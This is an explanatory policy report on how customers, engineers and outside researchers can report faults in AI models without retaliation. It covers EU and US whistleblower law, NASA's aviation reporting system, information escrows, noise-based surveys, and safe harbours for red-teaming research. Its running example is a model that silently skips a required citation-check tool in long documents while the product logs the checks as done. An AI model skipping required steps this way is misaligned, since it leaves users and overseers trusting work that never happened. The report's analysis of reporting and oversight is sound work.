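Some reporters will choose to give their names. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), only three staff members receive reports sent through the EU AI Office's channel, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, advised on the channel's policies but said it could not verify these protections in practice.

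It is unclear whether a customer's staff count as professionally connected to the provider. Pingen mentions employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, and AIWI adds suppliers, but neither mentions customers. However, the European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), introduces its own list of eligible people with the words "at least". It also covers breaches at "another organisation with which the reporting person is or was in contact" through work. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page describes the whistleblower route as open to people connected to "AI providers or deployers", which is wider still.

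An engineer at the drafting firm who has discussed the skipped citation checks with the provider's support team therefore has good reason to use the tool. The reason is weaker for a lawyer who uses the drafting product but has never dealt with the provider.

The tool is for individuals, so the report would have to come from the engineer rather than the firm. The firm could presumably agree to this and avoid signing anything, but it would give up a formal complainant's right to be heard before the Commission closes a case. An engineer who reported without asking the firm would be risking its API account. In a 40-person firm, colleagues could also easily guess who had reported.

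### What the provider's records can reveal

The AI Office can hide who wrote to it, but at some point it has to ask the provider about the fault. The provider can then compare the question with its records, which link each request to an account, a time and a model version, and often include the full text. Several kinds of detail would help it:

- A quoted prompt is the most dangerous, because one distinctive sentence can lead straight to the account that sent it.
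- A date or time limits the search to accounts that were active then.
- A model version does the same, especially if most customers have moved to a newer one.
- Unusual use stands out. The drafting firm's requests describe its citation-lookup tool to the model, so the provider could list every account that offers the model such a tool.
- Testing leaves its own trace. To establish that the model skips the check in one long document out of sixty, the firm may have sent hundreds of similar documents in a few days.

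There is no public sign that an AI provider has searched its logs for a reporter, but doing so wouldn't be hard. Suppose a provider has 2,000 business customers, and the AI Office's question reveals that the reporter does legal work, as 10% of customers do, sends very long documents, as 20% do, and still uses an older version of the model, as 5% do. The first detail leaves 200 customers, the second leaves 40 and the third leaves two.

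This assumes that the three features are unrelated. If half of the legal customers send long documents, rather than a fifth, five customers remain instead of two. The provider can still act on a list that short without being certain who made the report. For example, it might withdraw a discount from one of two suspects over a report that the other made.

Leaving one detail out of a report can greatly reduce the risk of retaliation. If the report didn't mention the model version, the provider would have 40 suspects instead of 2. If there were a 20% chance that the provider would punish one suspect at random, each customer's risk would fall from 10% to 0.5%.

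Follow-up questions can make a reporter easier to identify. The AI Office might reasonably ask the engineer through the secure inbox which version of the model they used, and if it repeated the answer to the provider, it would reveal the third detail itself. The office can read the exact prompts without passing them on, so a careful reporter should say which details are safe to repeat. None of this would protect a firm that filed the only support ticket about the fault.

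### Hiding the details and losing the evidence

A reporter can make the provider's search harder in several ways, but each has a cost.

| Measure | How it hides the reporter | What evidence it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing prompts | A search for the exact words fails | Proof that those words set off the fault |
| Waiting a few months | The report no longer follows closely on the firm's tests | The chance to reproduce the fault, if an update has removed it; possibly the provider's logs |
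| Pooling reports from several firms | The report contains only what the firms have in common | The exact circumstances and failure rate in any one product |
| Zero data retention | The provider has no text to search | The provider's copy, which could confirm the firm's own |

Paraphrasing is weaker protection than it used to be, because a provider can have its own models search the logs for requests that mean the same thing. For the same reason, the engineer shouldn't ask the provider's chatbot to do the rewriting. Inventing new documents that show the same fault works better. If the model skips the check in one document out of sixty, 300 invented filings have a 99% chance of showing at least one skip. The AI Office should preferably run them itself, because tests run by the firm would appear in the firm's account.

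If the fault is harmless, the firm loses nothing by waiting, but otherwise clients of law practices may suffer in the meantime. Waiting can also make the complaint pointless, since the provider may replace the model before anyone tests it.

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the text of a customer's requests or the model's answers. The firm has to set this up before it finds the fault. The provider will still need billing records, which show when an account was active, which model it used and how much text it sent. If the provider searches its logs and finds no trace of the fault, it may suspect the few customers whose text it doesn't keep.

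### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

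The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and punishes pilots who break its rules, set up a reporting programme the next year. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that this would protect the anonymity of the reporter and everyone else involved, and bring in more information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still funds it.

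ASRS reports are confidential at first and are later made anonymous. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of the report, and deletes its own copy of that information. It combines reports of the same event, publishes selected ones in a database, and destroys the originals. Analysts also remove anything that could identify the reporter indirectly, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*. In an older account, written after more than 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

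A pilot who has broken a rule gets something in return. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke it, but won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the pilot didn't break the rule deliberately;
- the event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

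The system received about 400 reports a month at first and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million in total. Its analysts had sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings, for example, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

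Most of these reports don't go to NASA first. In its 2025 estimates, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100, or 85%, from crews who had used their employer's safety form. The high volume is good evidence that people will report mistakes if they don't expect punishment, but much weaker evidence that they will report without their employer knowing.

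### What AI regulators could copy from NASA

Pilots mainly fear punishment by the FAA, which can promise not to punish them. An AI authority can't promise that a provider will renew a reporter's contract, but it could promise not to punish the reporter's own mistakes. The drafting firm has sold a product that recorded checks that never took place, so protection modelled on the FAA's would remove one of its reasons for keeping quiet.

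A separate body for receiving reports would also help. Its staff could speak to the engineer to understand the fault, then destroy the original report and any record of who the engineer was. The AI Office would receive only a general description, such as "the model sometimes skips a required tool in long documents", so it could not leak anything more specific. But nobody could then use the original report to prove that the provider had broken the law. NASA can accept this loss because it collects reports to prevent accidents, not to fine anyone, and it depends on other organisations to fix what it finds.

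### Holding a report until another one arrives

In an information escrow, a person gives a report to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) developed the idea in *Information Escrows*, mainly for reporting sexual harassment. A victim could deposit an allegation with instructions to forward it only if at least one other person accused the same harasser, so that nobody would have to be the first to come forward.

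The depositors also don't know whether anyone else has made an allegation, which makes matching reports more believable. If two firms describe the same skipped tool calls and haven't talked beforehand, neither can have copied the other.

Ayres and Unkovic suggest that escrows could also collect reports of drug side effects. Doctors and patients hold these back partly because others may blame the doctor for a wrong prescription or the patient for not following instructions. The drafting firm has a similar worry, because the provider could blame the way the firm built its product. For drugs, Ayres and Unkovic would wait for perhaps about 10,000 reports, rather than two. An AI fault that others can reproduce should need far fewer than 10,000.

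The value of an escrow depends heavily on how many firms see the fault. The table compares direct complaints, which each firm has a 9% chance of making, to reports through an escrow. The escrow needs two reports, but it feels safe enough that 40% of firms use it. Both percentages are invented, and the firms decide independently.

| Firms that see the fault | Chance that a direct complaint arrives | Chance that the escrow releases a pair |
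|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 16% |
| 5 | 38% | 66% |
| 10 | 61% | 95% |

The escrow does much better with five or ten witnesses. If there is only one, it fails completely, however safe the firm feels, because no second report will come. Ayres and Unkovic accept that some reports would never be released, and conclude that escrows suit wrongs that more than one person is likely to know about.

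An escrow could reduce the number of useful complaints if firms that would have complained directly deposited their reports instead. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors file their complaints alone at any time. If a report had no match after, say, three months, the intermediary could write to ask the firm that drafted it whether it wanted to complain alone.

Complaints about AI faults are harder to match than complaints about people. A harassment escrow can match allegations by the name of the accused, but two complaints about the same AI provider may describe unrelated faults. A law firm's missing citation check and a hospital's missing drug check, on the other hand, may be the same fault. The intermediary would need technical staff to read the reports closely enough to notice this, and depositors would need to trust those staff as well.

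### Adding false complaints on purpose

Another design protects reporters by mixing false complaints with the true ones. Suppose the AI Office surveys 1,000 downstream firms, asking whether their provider has hidden a known fault from them, and 100 answer "problem". Before anyone sees the answers, software changes a random 20% of the 900 "no problem" answers to "problem". The office then has 280 recorded problems, or 28%, and can work backwards:

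true rate = (recorded rate − 20%) ÷ (100% − 20%) = 8% ÷ 80% = 10%

If the provider obtained the list, it would find 280 firms marked as having a problem, only 100 of which had reported one. Any of those firms could say that the software had added its mark. Heath (2024), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, calls this method "hard garbling". In an older version, respondents add the noise themselves, for example by rolling a die in private to decide which question to answer, but they often don't follow the instructions. Hard garbling avoids this problem because the software adds the noise.

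Noise makes the estimate less precise, so the office in this example would need about 3.5 times as many firms to match the accuracy of truthful answers without noise. The noise is still worth adding if most firms with a problem would otherwise hide it.

The best test of the method is a survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, described in J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, in which deniability roughly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment. The manufacturer employed more than 25,000 people, and the researchers randomly divided those they surveyed into nine groups, which received different combinations of three methods. Interviewers told some workers that the survey would automatically record one in five answers about harassment as "yes", chatted with some first to build trust, and didn't ask some about their supervisor and production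 team. A comparison group got an ordinary direct survey.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues found in the later version of *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* that only the noise clearly increased reports of all three kinds of harassment. In an early draft (2022), they had found that leaving out the identifying questions increased reports of threats and physical harassment, but this result did not hold up.

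Every worker in the study had received a strong promise of confidentiality, so the promise alone wasn't enough. The experiment didn't really test whether anonymity would have been enough, because the researchers worked with the manufacturer's human resources department and phoned the workers, who could assume that the caller knew who they were. The experiment does support giving people a believable way to deny that they complained.

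### Can noise reveal a fault that one firm has seen?

Suppose the AI Office asks 2,000 firms about skipped tool calls, and only the drafting firm has noticed any. The software would add about 400 false reports, and that number would typically vary by about 18 in either direction by chance, so one true report would make no visible difference to the total.

Boudreau and colleagues describe a version that fixes the number of changes in advance. The software could choose exactly 400 firms and record "problem" for each, whatever it said. A total of 401 would then show that a firm had really reported a problem, but there would be only an 80% chance of getting that total, because the drafting firm might already be among the 400. A single firm that ticked the wrong box would also produce the same result. They also warn that this version gives less protection if the data leak.

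The larger difficulty is that the office has to know what to ask. Nobody would include a question about skipped citation checks in a questionnaire before a firm had reported them. A broader question, such as whether the model had recently failed in a way the documentation didn't mention, would catch more faults but provide little detail about any of them. Free-text answers would reveal who the real reporters were, because the software can't convincingly invent 400 detailed descriptions of faults.

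Adding noise to answers is therefore best suited to regular surveys about common problems. The AI Office could use these surveys to compare providers, but it could not accuse a provider based on a single answer. The theory of intimidation suggests a further use of noise. If an authority sometimes investigates without a complaint, a provider under investigation can't be sure that anyone reported it, which helps protect real complainants.

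### What existing AI schemes offer

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. MITRE says that anyone can submit an incident through its public site and that a group of trusted contributors receives protected, anonymised data. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) says useful reports can include the parts of the AI system affected, its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected. In its plans for the following year, MITRE (2025) promised to share information about attacks and failures more quickly.

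Organisations that submit incidents to MITRE's scheme can join the group that receives the data, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). This gives the drafting firm an incentive to report, since it would gain little from warning other customers but might gain a lot from reading their warnings. However, MITRE has to know which organisation the firm is before admitting it to the group. The firm would therefore be anonymous only to the other members, while MITRE would know its identity and keep it confidential.

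Those members may include companies that sell AI. Microsoft, for example, took part in the wider programme behind the scheme. A record detailed enough to help other firms defend themselves might also be detailed enough for a provider to identify the reporter from its logs. MITRE isn't a regulator, so it can't make the provider answer.

Reports to California's incident portal go to public officials, but the portal doesn't cover faults like the skipped citation checks. For the drafting firm's engineer, the EU's whistleblower tool is the most useful of the three, as long as the AI Office handles the details carefully.

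### When only one firm has seen the fault

The office could treat the engineer's report as a tip and collect its own evidence. A specialist would first broaden the description from skipped citation checks to any skipped tool. The office would then test the model on long documents from law, medicine and accounting, 300 from each field. If the fault appeared in all three, the office could show the provider its own results without mentioning legal drafting. Including these tests in a larger batch that the office runs anyway would be safer still, because the provider couldn't infer a complaint from the choice of subject.

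The same approach might work for the evidence that the provider knew about the fault. The support engineer's email to the drafting firm would identify the firm. But the Commission can demand information from the provider, so it could ask for a year of support records about tool use. If other customers had reported the fault, their tickets would be in those records too, and the office wouldn't need the email.

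This takes more work than forwarding a complaint, and it won't always succeed. Some faults appear only with a customer's private data or combination of tools. Others disappear with the next update, leaving the customer's old logs as the only proof. The office can keep those logs confidential for a while, but if it relies on them in a case against the provider, their contents will probably identify the customer, who will then need protection from retaliation by the provider.

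## What protects a customer or researcher who reports a provider?

EU whistleblower law probably protects an engineer who reports an AI provider, and it may also protect the engineer's employer. In the United States, California's SB 53 and the main federal bill protect only workers, so neither would help the drafting firm keep its API access. Outside researchers rely mostly on promises from the companies they test. How quickly protection takes effect matters as much as whom it covers, because a firm that loses its model overnight may close before a court rules.

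### The engineer and the firm in Europe

Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned of through work. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act. Reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office qualify for protection on the same terms as reports to national authorities. A person who reported anonymously is still protected if the provider later identifies them.

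The drafting firm's engineer probably qualifies for protection, because the European Union left the list of eligible people open-ended. The engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, so an honest mistake about why the model skips citation checks would not remove that protection.

The directive also helps a reporter use the support engineer's email, which the provider might call confidential. Under Article 21, reporters do not violate a confidentiality clause by disclosing information if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

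These rules apply to more than employers. The directive bans every form of retaliation, including loss of business and the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services. It would also stop the drafting firm from firing an engineer who had reported without asking.

The firm's own protection depends on who made the report. Only a human being can be a "reporting person", but Article 4 extends the protective measures to companies that the reporter owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. A recital in the European Union's original text lists refusing to provide services as an example of indirect retaliation against such a company. So if the engineer used the AI Office's whistleblower tool and the provider responded by closing the firm's account, the firm would have a good claim.

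The firm's position is weaker if it files a formal complaint under Article 89(2), because the complainant is then a company. Its lawyers could argue that the manager who signed the form is the reporter and that the firm is the connected company. This argument is reasonable because the manager learned of the fault through work and the form records their name and role. But the AI Act's complaint rules have applied only since August 2026, so the firm might be the first to make it.

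Article 21 also makes retaliation easier to prove. If a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and whoever caused the harm must prove that they had "duly justified grounds". However, this presumption covers harm "suffered by the reporting person". If the provider closes the firm's account, the firm loses its product, while the engineer who reported may keep their job and salary. Under a literal reading, the firm would have to prove the provider's motive. A founder who owned the firm could more easily claim a personal loss, and national laws may offer more protection than the directive requires.

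### American protection stops at the workplace

California's SB 53 gives customers, outside researchers and contractors no protection from retaliation. It protects only a frontier developer's "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer's other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Even a covered employee is protected only if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the state's frontier AI rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The second ground has the same high threshold as the state's incident scheme.

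U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced in May 2025, sets a lower bar. It would protect reports of any AI-related breach of federal law, and of any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this the bill's most important feature, because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal.

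The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, but only against employers, meaning those who pay them for work. The drafting firm pays its provider. An American engineer in the same position could therefore use the law against the drafting firm, but not against the provider that had closed the firm's account.

The bill would protect outside testers whom the provider pays as contractors, but probably not those who refuse payment to stay independent. It would therefore give the least help to the testers whose findings the public has most reason to trust.

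AIWI (2026) has proposed a much broader amendment, which would cover everyone who has received access to a system under a written agreement. Read literally, that includes every business customer that has signed a provider's terms. Congress would also have to rewrite the ban itself, which mentions terms of employment and contract work but not access to a service. AIWI's amendment would also protect people who lawfully help someone else report, which might encourage a second firm to confirm the skipped checks.

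None of this was law by August 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed the bill still in committee in June, with no action since its introduction. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a separate draft by two House members, the Great American AI Act, contains its own whistleblower protections but would also override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so safety staff in California could lose some of their protection if Congress drafts the replacement carelessly.

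A proposed reporting scheme for AI incidents at the US Defense Department is unusual because it would protect reporters' contracts. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's alert, quotes the draft's promise that a person who reports in good faith will not suffer adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". The firm warns contractors that this promise may protect them less than they hope.

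| | Who has protection | Does it cover a lost business contract? | What the reporter must show | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | People who learned of a breach through work; companies connected with them | Yes | The report and the harm; a connected company may also have to prove motive | Duly justified grounds |
| SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | No | That the report contributed to the punishment | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
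| Federal bill | Employees and independent contractors | Only a contractor's own work | The same as SB 53, under rules borrowed from aviation law | The same as SB 53 |
| Defense Department proposal | People who report AI incidents in good faith | Yes, for defence contracts | That the report alone caused the punishment | Any other reason may be enough |

### Why motive is so hard to prove

Suppose the provider learns of the drafting firm's complaint and has its staff review the firm's account. They find that two lawyers at one practice share a login, which breaks the terms, and suspend the firm. The breach is real, but nobody would have looked for it without the complaint.

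Under the Defense Department's wording, a firm in this position would probably lose, because the report was not the only reason for the suspension. California's test would suit the firm much better, because the provider would have to prove that it would have suspended the firm even without the complaint. That would be hard to prove if hundreds of other customers shared logins and kept their accounts. The EU test falls somewhere in between, since courts could reasonably disagree about whether a trivial breach is a "duly justified" ground for cutting off a whole company.

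Broad contract terms also make suspicious timing weaker evidence of retaliation. Suppose a provider suspends 1% of its business customers in any three months for ordinary reasons, and complaining adds a 2% chance of retaliation. Out of 1,000 customers that complain, the provider would suspend about 30 in the next three months, 20 of them in retaliation. A judge who knew only the dates would be right to suspect retaliation. If broader terms raised the ordinary rate to 4%, the provider would suspend about 60 complainants, only a third of them in retaliation. A suspended customer would then need evidence beyond the date, nearly all of which the provider holds.

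Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An employee at least has colleagues who may have overheard something, whereas the drafting firm might have only an automated email as evidence.

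It would help if providers had to record the reason for each suspension when they impose it, along with what prompted the review and how they treated other customers who committed the same breach. A court could then compare cases without guessing what a manager was thinking.

Providers can fairly object to shifting the burden of proof in customers' favor. A company that expects to lose its account for real misuse could file a complaint first and then call the suspension retaliation. The directive partly guards against this by requiring reasonable grounds for the report and by making EU countries punish people who knowingly report false information. But a true complaint from a company that is also misusing the model would pass both tests, so a court must still be able to let the provider block dangerous use.

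To benefit from the presumption, a reporter also has to tell the court, and therefore the provider, that they made a report. If a firm complains in confidence and then loses its account to an automated error, suing would reveal to the provider that the firm had complained.

### What researchers have asked for

A university researcher who tests models for a living could also use the EU directive, but it fits research badly. It protects reports of breaches of the law, and a model that gives dangerous answers doesn't necessarily break any law. Researchers who publish their results are usually protected only if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can publish sooner and keep that protection if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if going to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

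*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies protect researchers directly. Most providers' terms forbade red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. It omits most details to protect the people involved, so readers can't check whether the companies had other reasons. One co-author, Reid Southen, is an artist Midjourney banned.

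Under the legal half of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the US anti-hacking law, make no copyright claims against them for bypassing technical protections, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

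That would not help a researcher whose account the company had closed, so the technical half deals with access. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because it might hurt the company. It would also offer an independent review of applications and a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and would reinstate accounts it had penalised by mistake for good-faith work.

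In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, stay away from other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company that adopts such a rule should state that the rule doesn't restrict reports to a regulator. Otherwise the company could argue that a researcher who wrote to the AI Office in the first week had broken the rules and lost the protection.

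The case for both promises rests on researchers' accounts of what they avoided. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard that some researchers chose milder problems, such as attacks that produce text instead of shocking images, because they were unsure how companies would react. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed, since it leaves out anyone the same worries kept from starting. These accounts are decent evidence that fear changes what researchers study, but they don't show how many dangerous flaws went unreported as a result.

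### Would a broad promise shelter misuse?

Providers can object that someone who wants help making a weapon would claim to be a researcher. A provider sees only the requests, and a good test of a safeguard looks exactly like an attempt to defeat it.

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court or independent reviewer could judge afterwards. Someone who broke the law, kept a dangerous finding for their own use or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. Criminal law would still apply in full, so the promise would give a malicious user no additional freedom. They also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, a decision that Meta and Anthropic at the time reserved to their "sole discretion".

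This answer is convincing for lawsuits, which take place long after the test. It is less convincing for blocked accounts, because a provider that sees repeated requests about growing a pathogen has to decide within minutes whether to block the account. The provider can restore the account if the user is later found to have been honest, but that doesn't justify leaving every such account open in the meantime.

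Researchers studying dangerous subjects therefore need approval in advance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations grant it. Each institution would have its own API keys, which identify its account, and would be responsible for any misuse by people using them. The provider would know which institution had authorised a request but would not choose the researcher. They warn that the scheme would fail if companies picked only a few friendly partners. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, by contrast, OpenAI itself approves specialists in advance.

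Research into ordinary faults needs much less of this. If a researcher feeds a model long court filings and counts the checks it skips, a provider could not mistake that for an attack, so it could safely promise to leave such accounts alone.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

Before the 2024 proposal appeared, OpenAI saw an early draft and widened its safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous.

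In March 2025, many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which borrows from the way software companies handle security flaws. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes at every major provider with legal protection for those who use them, and a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it affects. Sharing reports is important because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. It could also help the drafting firm, because if the centre told five providers that models sometimes skip a required tool in long documents, none of them could easily tell whose customer had noticed. But the centre would coordinate repairs and couldn't punish a provider that did nothing.

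In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt for their own systems. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. These promises closely match the legal half of the 2024 proposal but cover less of the technical half, so a researcher who depends on an account should also ask whether the company will keep it open.

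The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further by committing signatories with the most advanced models to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to monitor a model after its release. Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or published findings, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those in the 2024 proposal. A provider that breaks this promise could get in trouble with the Commission. But each company sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, and a researcher who doesn't meet them gets no access and isn't covered by the promise.

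American lawmakers have done less. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protection and safe harbours for outside evaluators in their report for California's governor, but SB 53 contains only the whistleblower protection. The Federation of American Scientists asked Congress to include a safe harbour for generative AI research in a proposed platform transparency law. The law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected federal AI bills (2026) listed only one as enacted by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

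Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can, among other things, keep testing from one model release to the next. Even a generous safe harbour does not guarantee this, because a provider could leave a critic's account open, as promised, and still never invite that critic to test anything before release.

### A right of access in place of a promise

The EU has given researchers who study social media a legal right to some of the data they need. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access "without undue delay" to data that is already public on their sites. Researchers outside universities can qualify, but all must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. They may use the data only to study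 systemic risks in the EU. A platform has no right to refuse researchers access because it disliked their earlier work.

The Commission enforced this right against X in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The other two breaches concerned paid verification marks and X's advertising archive, so only part of the fine reflects the treatment of researchers. The decision shows that a company can't use its terms of service to cancel a legal right, although it can cancel a voluntary promise that way.

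The decision came two years after the Commission opened the case, and X then challenged it in court. A national court can be much faster. In February 2025, within days of a request from the campaign group Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group access to public data about the German election. X contested the order, and the election took place before the dispute ended.

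AI law has no equivalent right. The AI Act lets the Commission test a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to test it, but it doesn't entitle researchers to get back accounts that a provider has closed. A chatbot's search service could fall under Article 40(12) if enough people used it, but that article covers only public data, such as posts on X, and a model's answers appear only to the person who asked. Longpre and colleagues note that this gives AI companies more control over research than social media companies have.

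An AI version would therefore need to give researchers the right to ask questions. It could let any researcher who meets published conditions buy ordinary API access at the normal price, and have an outside body decide disputes over refusals. This would cost providers little, because they already sell the same access to the public. It would not settle harder questions, such as who may test a model with its safeguards removed.

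### Getting the service back in time

The drafting firm earns $200,000 a month from its product and might need three months to rebuild it on another model. These figures show how much the timing of a remedy matters:

| What happens | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| Overnight suspension, with compensation after two years | $600,000, repaid only if the firm wins |
| 30 days' notice | $400,000 |
| Official order restoring access after 60 days | $400,000 |
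| Court order restoring access after two weeks | About $93,000 |
| 90 days' notice | None |

Compensation is the usual remedy in a contract dispute, but it is the least useful one here because the firm might not survive long enough to collect it. The amount could also be small, because providers' contracts exclude lost revenue. The EU directive may help, since it requires full compensation and doesn't let an agreement limit the rights it grants. A firm that qualified as a connected company could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The same rule should override a clause that sends every dispute to arbitration.

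The federal bill would reinstate a dismissed worker in the same job with the same seniority, and award double back pay. The equivalent for a customer would be restoring the account at its old price and request limit. But the bill sends workers to the Department of Labor first and lets them sue only if the department has not decided within 180 days. The aviation procedure it borrows lets the department order provisional reinstatement earlier, after an investigation that should take 60 days. Even if the department met that deadline, a firm cut off under similar rules would have gone two months without a product.

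An interim order, which a court can make before deciding the case, comes closest to what the drafting firm needs. SB 53 has a well-designed version for safety staff. A judge can grant it on reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider whether the punishment will frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The developer may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. If California extended this to customers, a judge could keep the firm's product running while letting the provider block requests that were actually dangerous. The EU directive also provides for interim relief but leaves the details to national law, so the speed of relief will vary by country.

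A court order can't easily undo less visible retaliation. A firm that reports its provider might persuade a judge to restore its account, but it would have trouble showing that the provider would otherwise have invited it to the next preview.

Notice requirements apply whatever the provider's motive. If a provider had to give every customer 90 days' notice before ending a contract, the drafting firm could rebuild its product without proving anything or admitting that it had complained. Some laws already require notice. The EU's 2019 regulation on online marketplaces required them to explain suspensions to sellers and normally to give 30 days' notice before dropping a seller. It doesn't cover the drafting firm, because an API connects the firm to a model, not to customers. French commercial law is broader. A company that ends or sharply reduces an established business relationship can owe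 damages if it didn't give enough written notice for a relationship of that length.

Notice rules need an exception for real danger. Without one, OpenAI could have to spend another 90 days supplying the maker of a teddy bear that explains how to light matches. A provider could abuse the exception by calling any breach an emergency, so lawmakers could limit it to specific, serious harm and require the provider to state the harm in writing and restore service once the customer has dealt with it. Providers would lose some flexibility. Anthropic, for example, would have had to supply Windsurf for three more months while OpenAI was trying to buy the company. That is a small burden for a large provider, and the rule would protect customers from mistaken bans as well as deliberate ones.

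## Can inspections and outside audits replace complaints?

Inspections and audits can replace complaints only for faults that someone has thought to look for. The European Commission can now demand as much access to a model as the provider's staff have, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Neither would find the skipped citation checks unless an inspector or auditor happened to test for them. A compulsory questionnaire could collect what customers know without relying on them to volunteer it, but the AI Office would probably need a new legal power to send one.

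### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission doesn't need a complaint to evaluate a general-purpose model. It can do so when it can't tell from the provider's documents whether the provider is obeying the law, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The power has applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how often the Commission will use it.

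Under the implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July, the Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights and access to the computers that host it when evaluating a model. It may also inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is answering. The Commission sets the deadline and can require a minimum connection speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

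Article 2 of the regulation also lets the Commission make the provider switch off any logging that could track the tests, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This could greatly help the drafting firm, because the AI Office could run the firm's own long documents through the model without leaving the provider a record to compare with the firm's account.

This protection has gaps. The provider receives a formal decision, so it knows the Commission is testing its model. The Commission would also struggle to confirm from outside that every log was off. If the tests led to a case, the provider could see some of the evidence through its right of access to the file.

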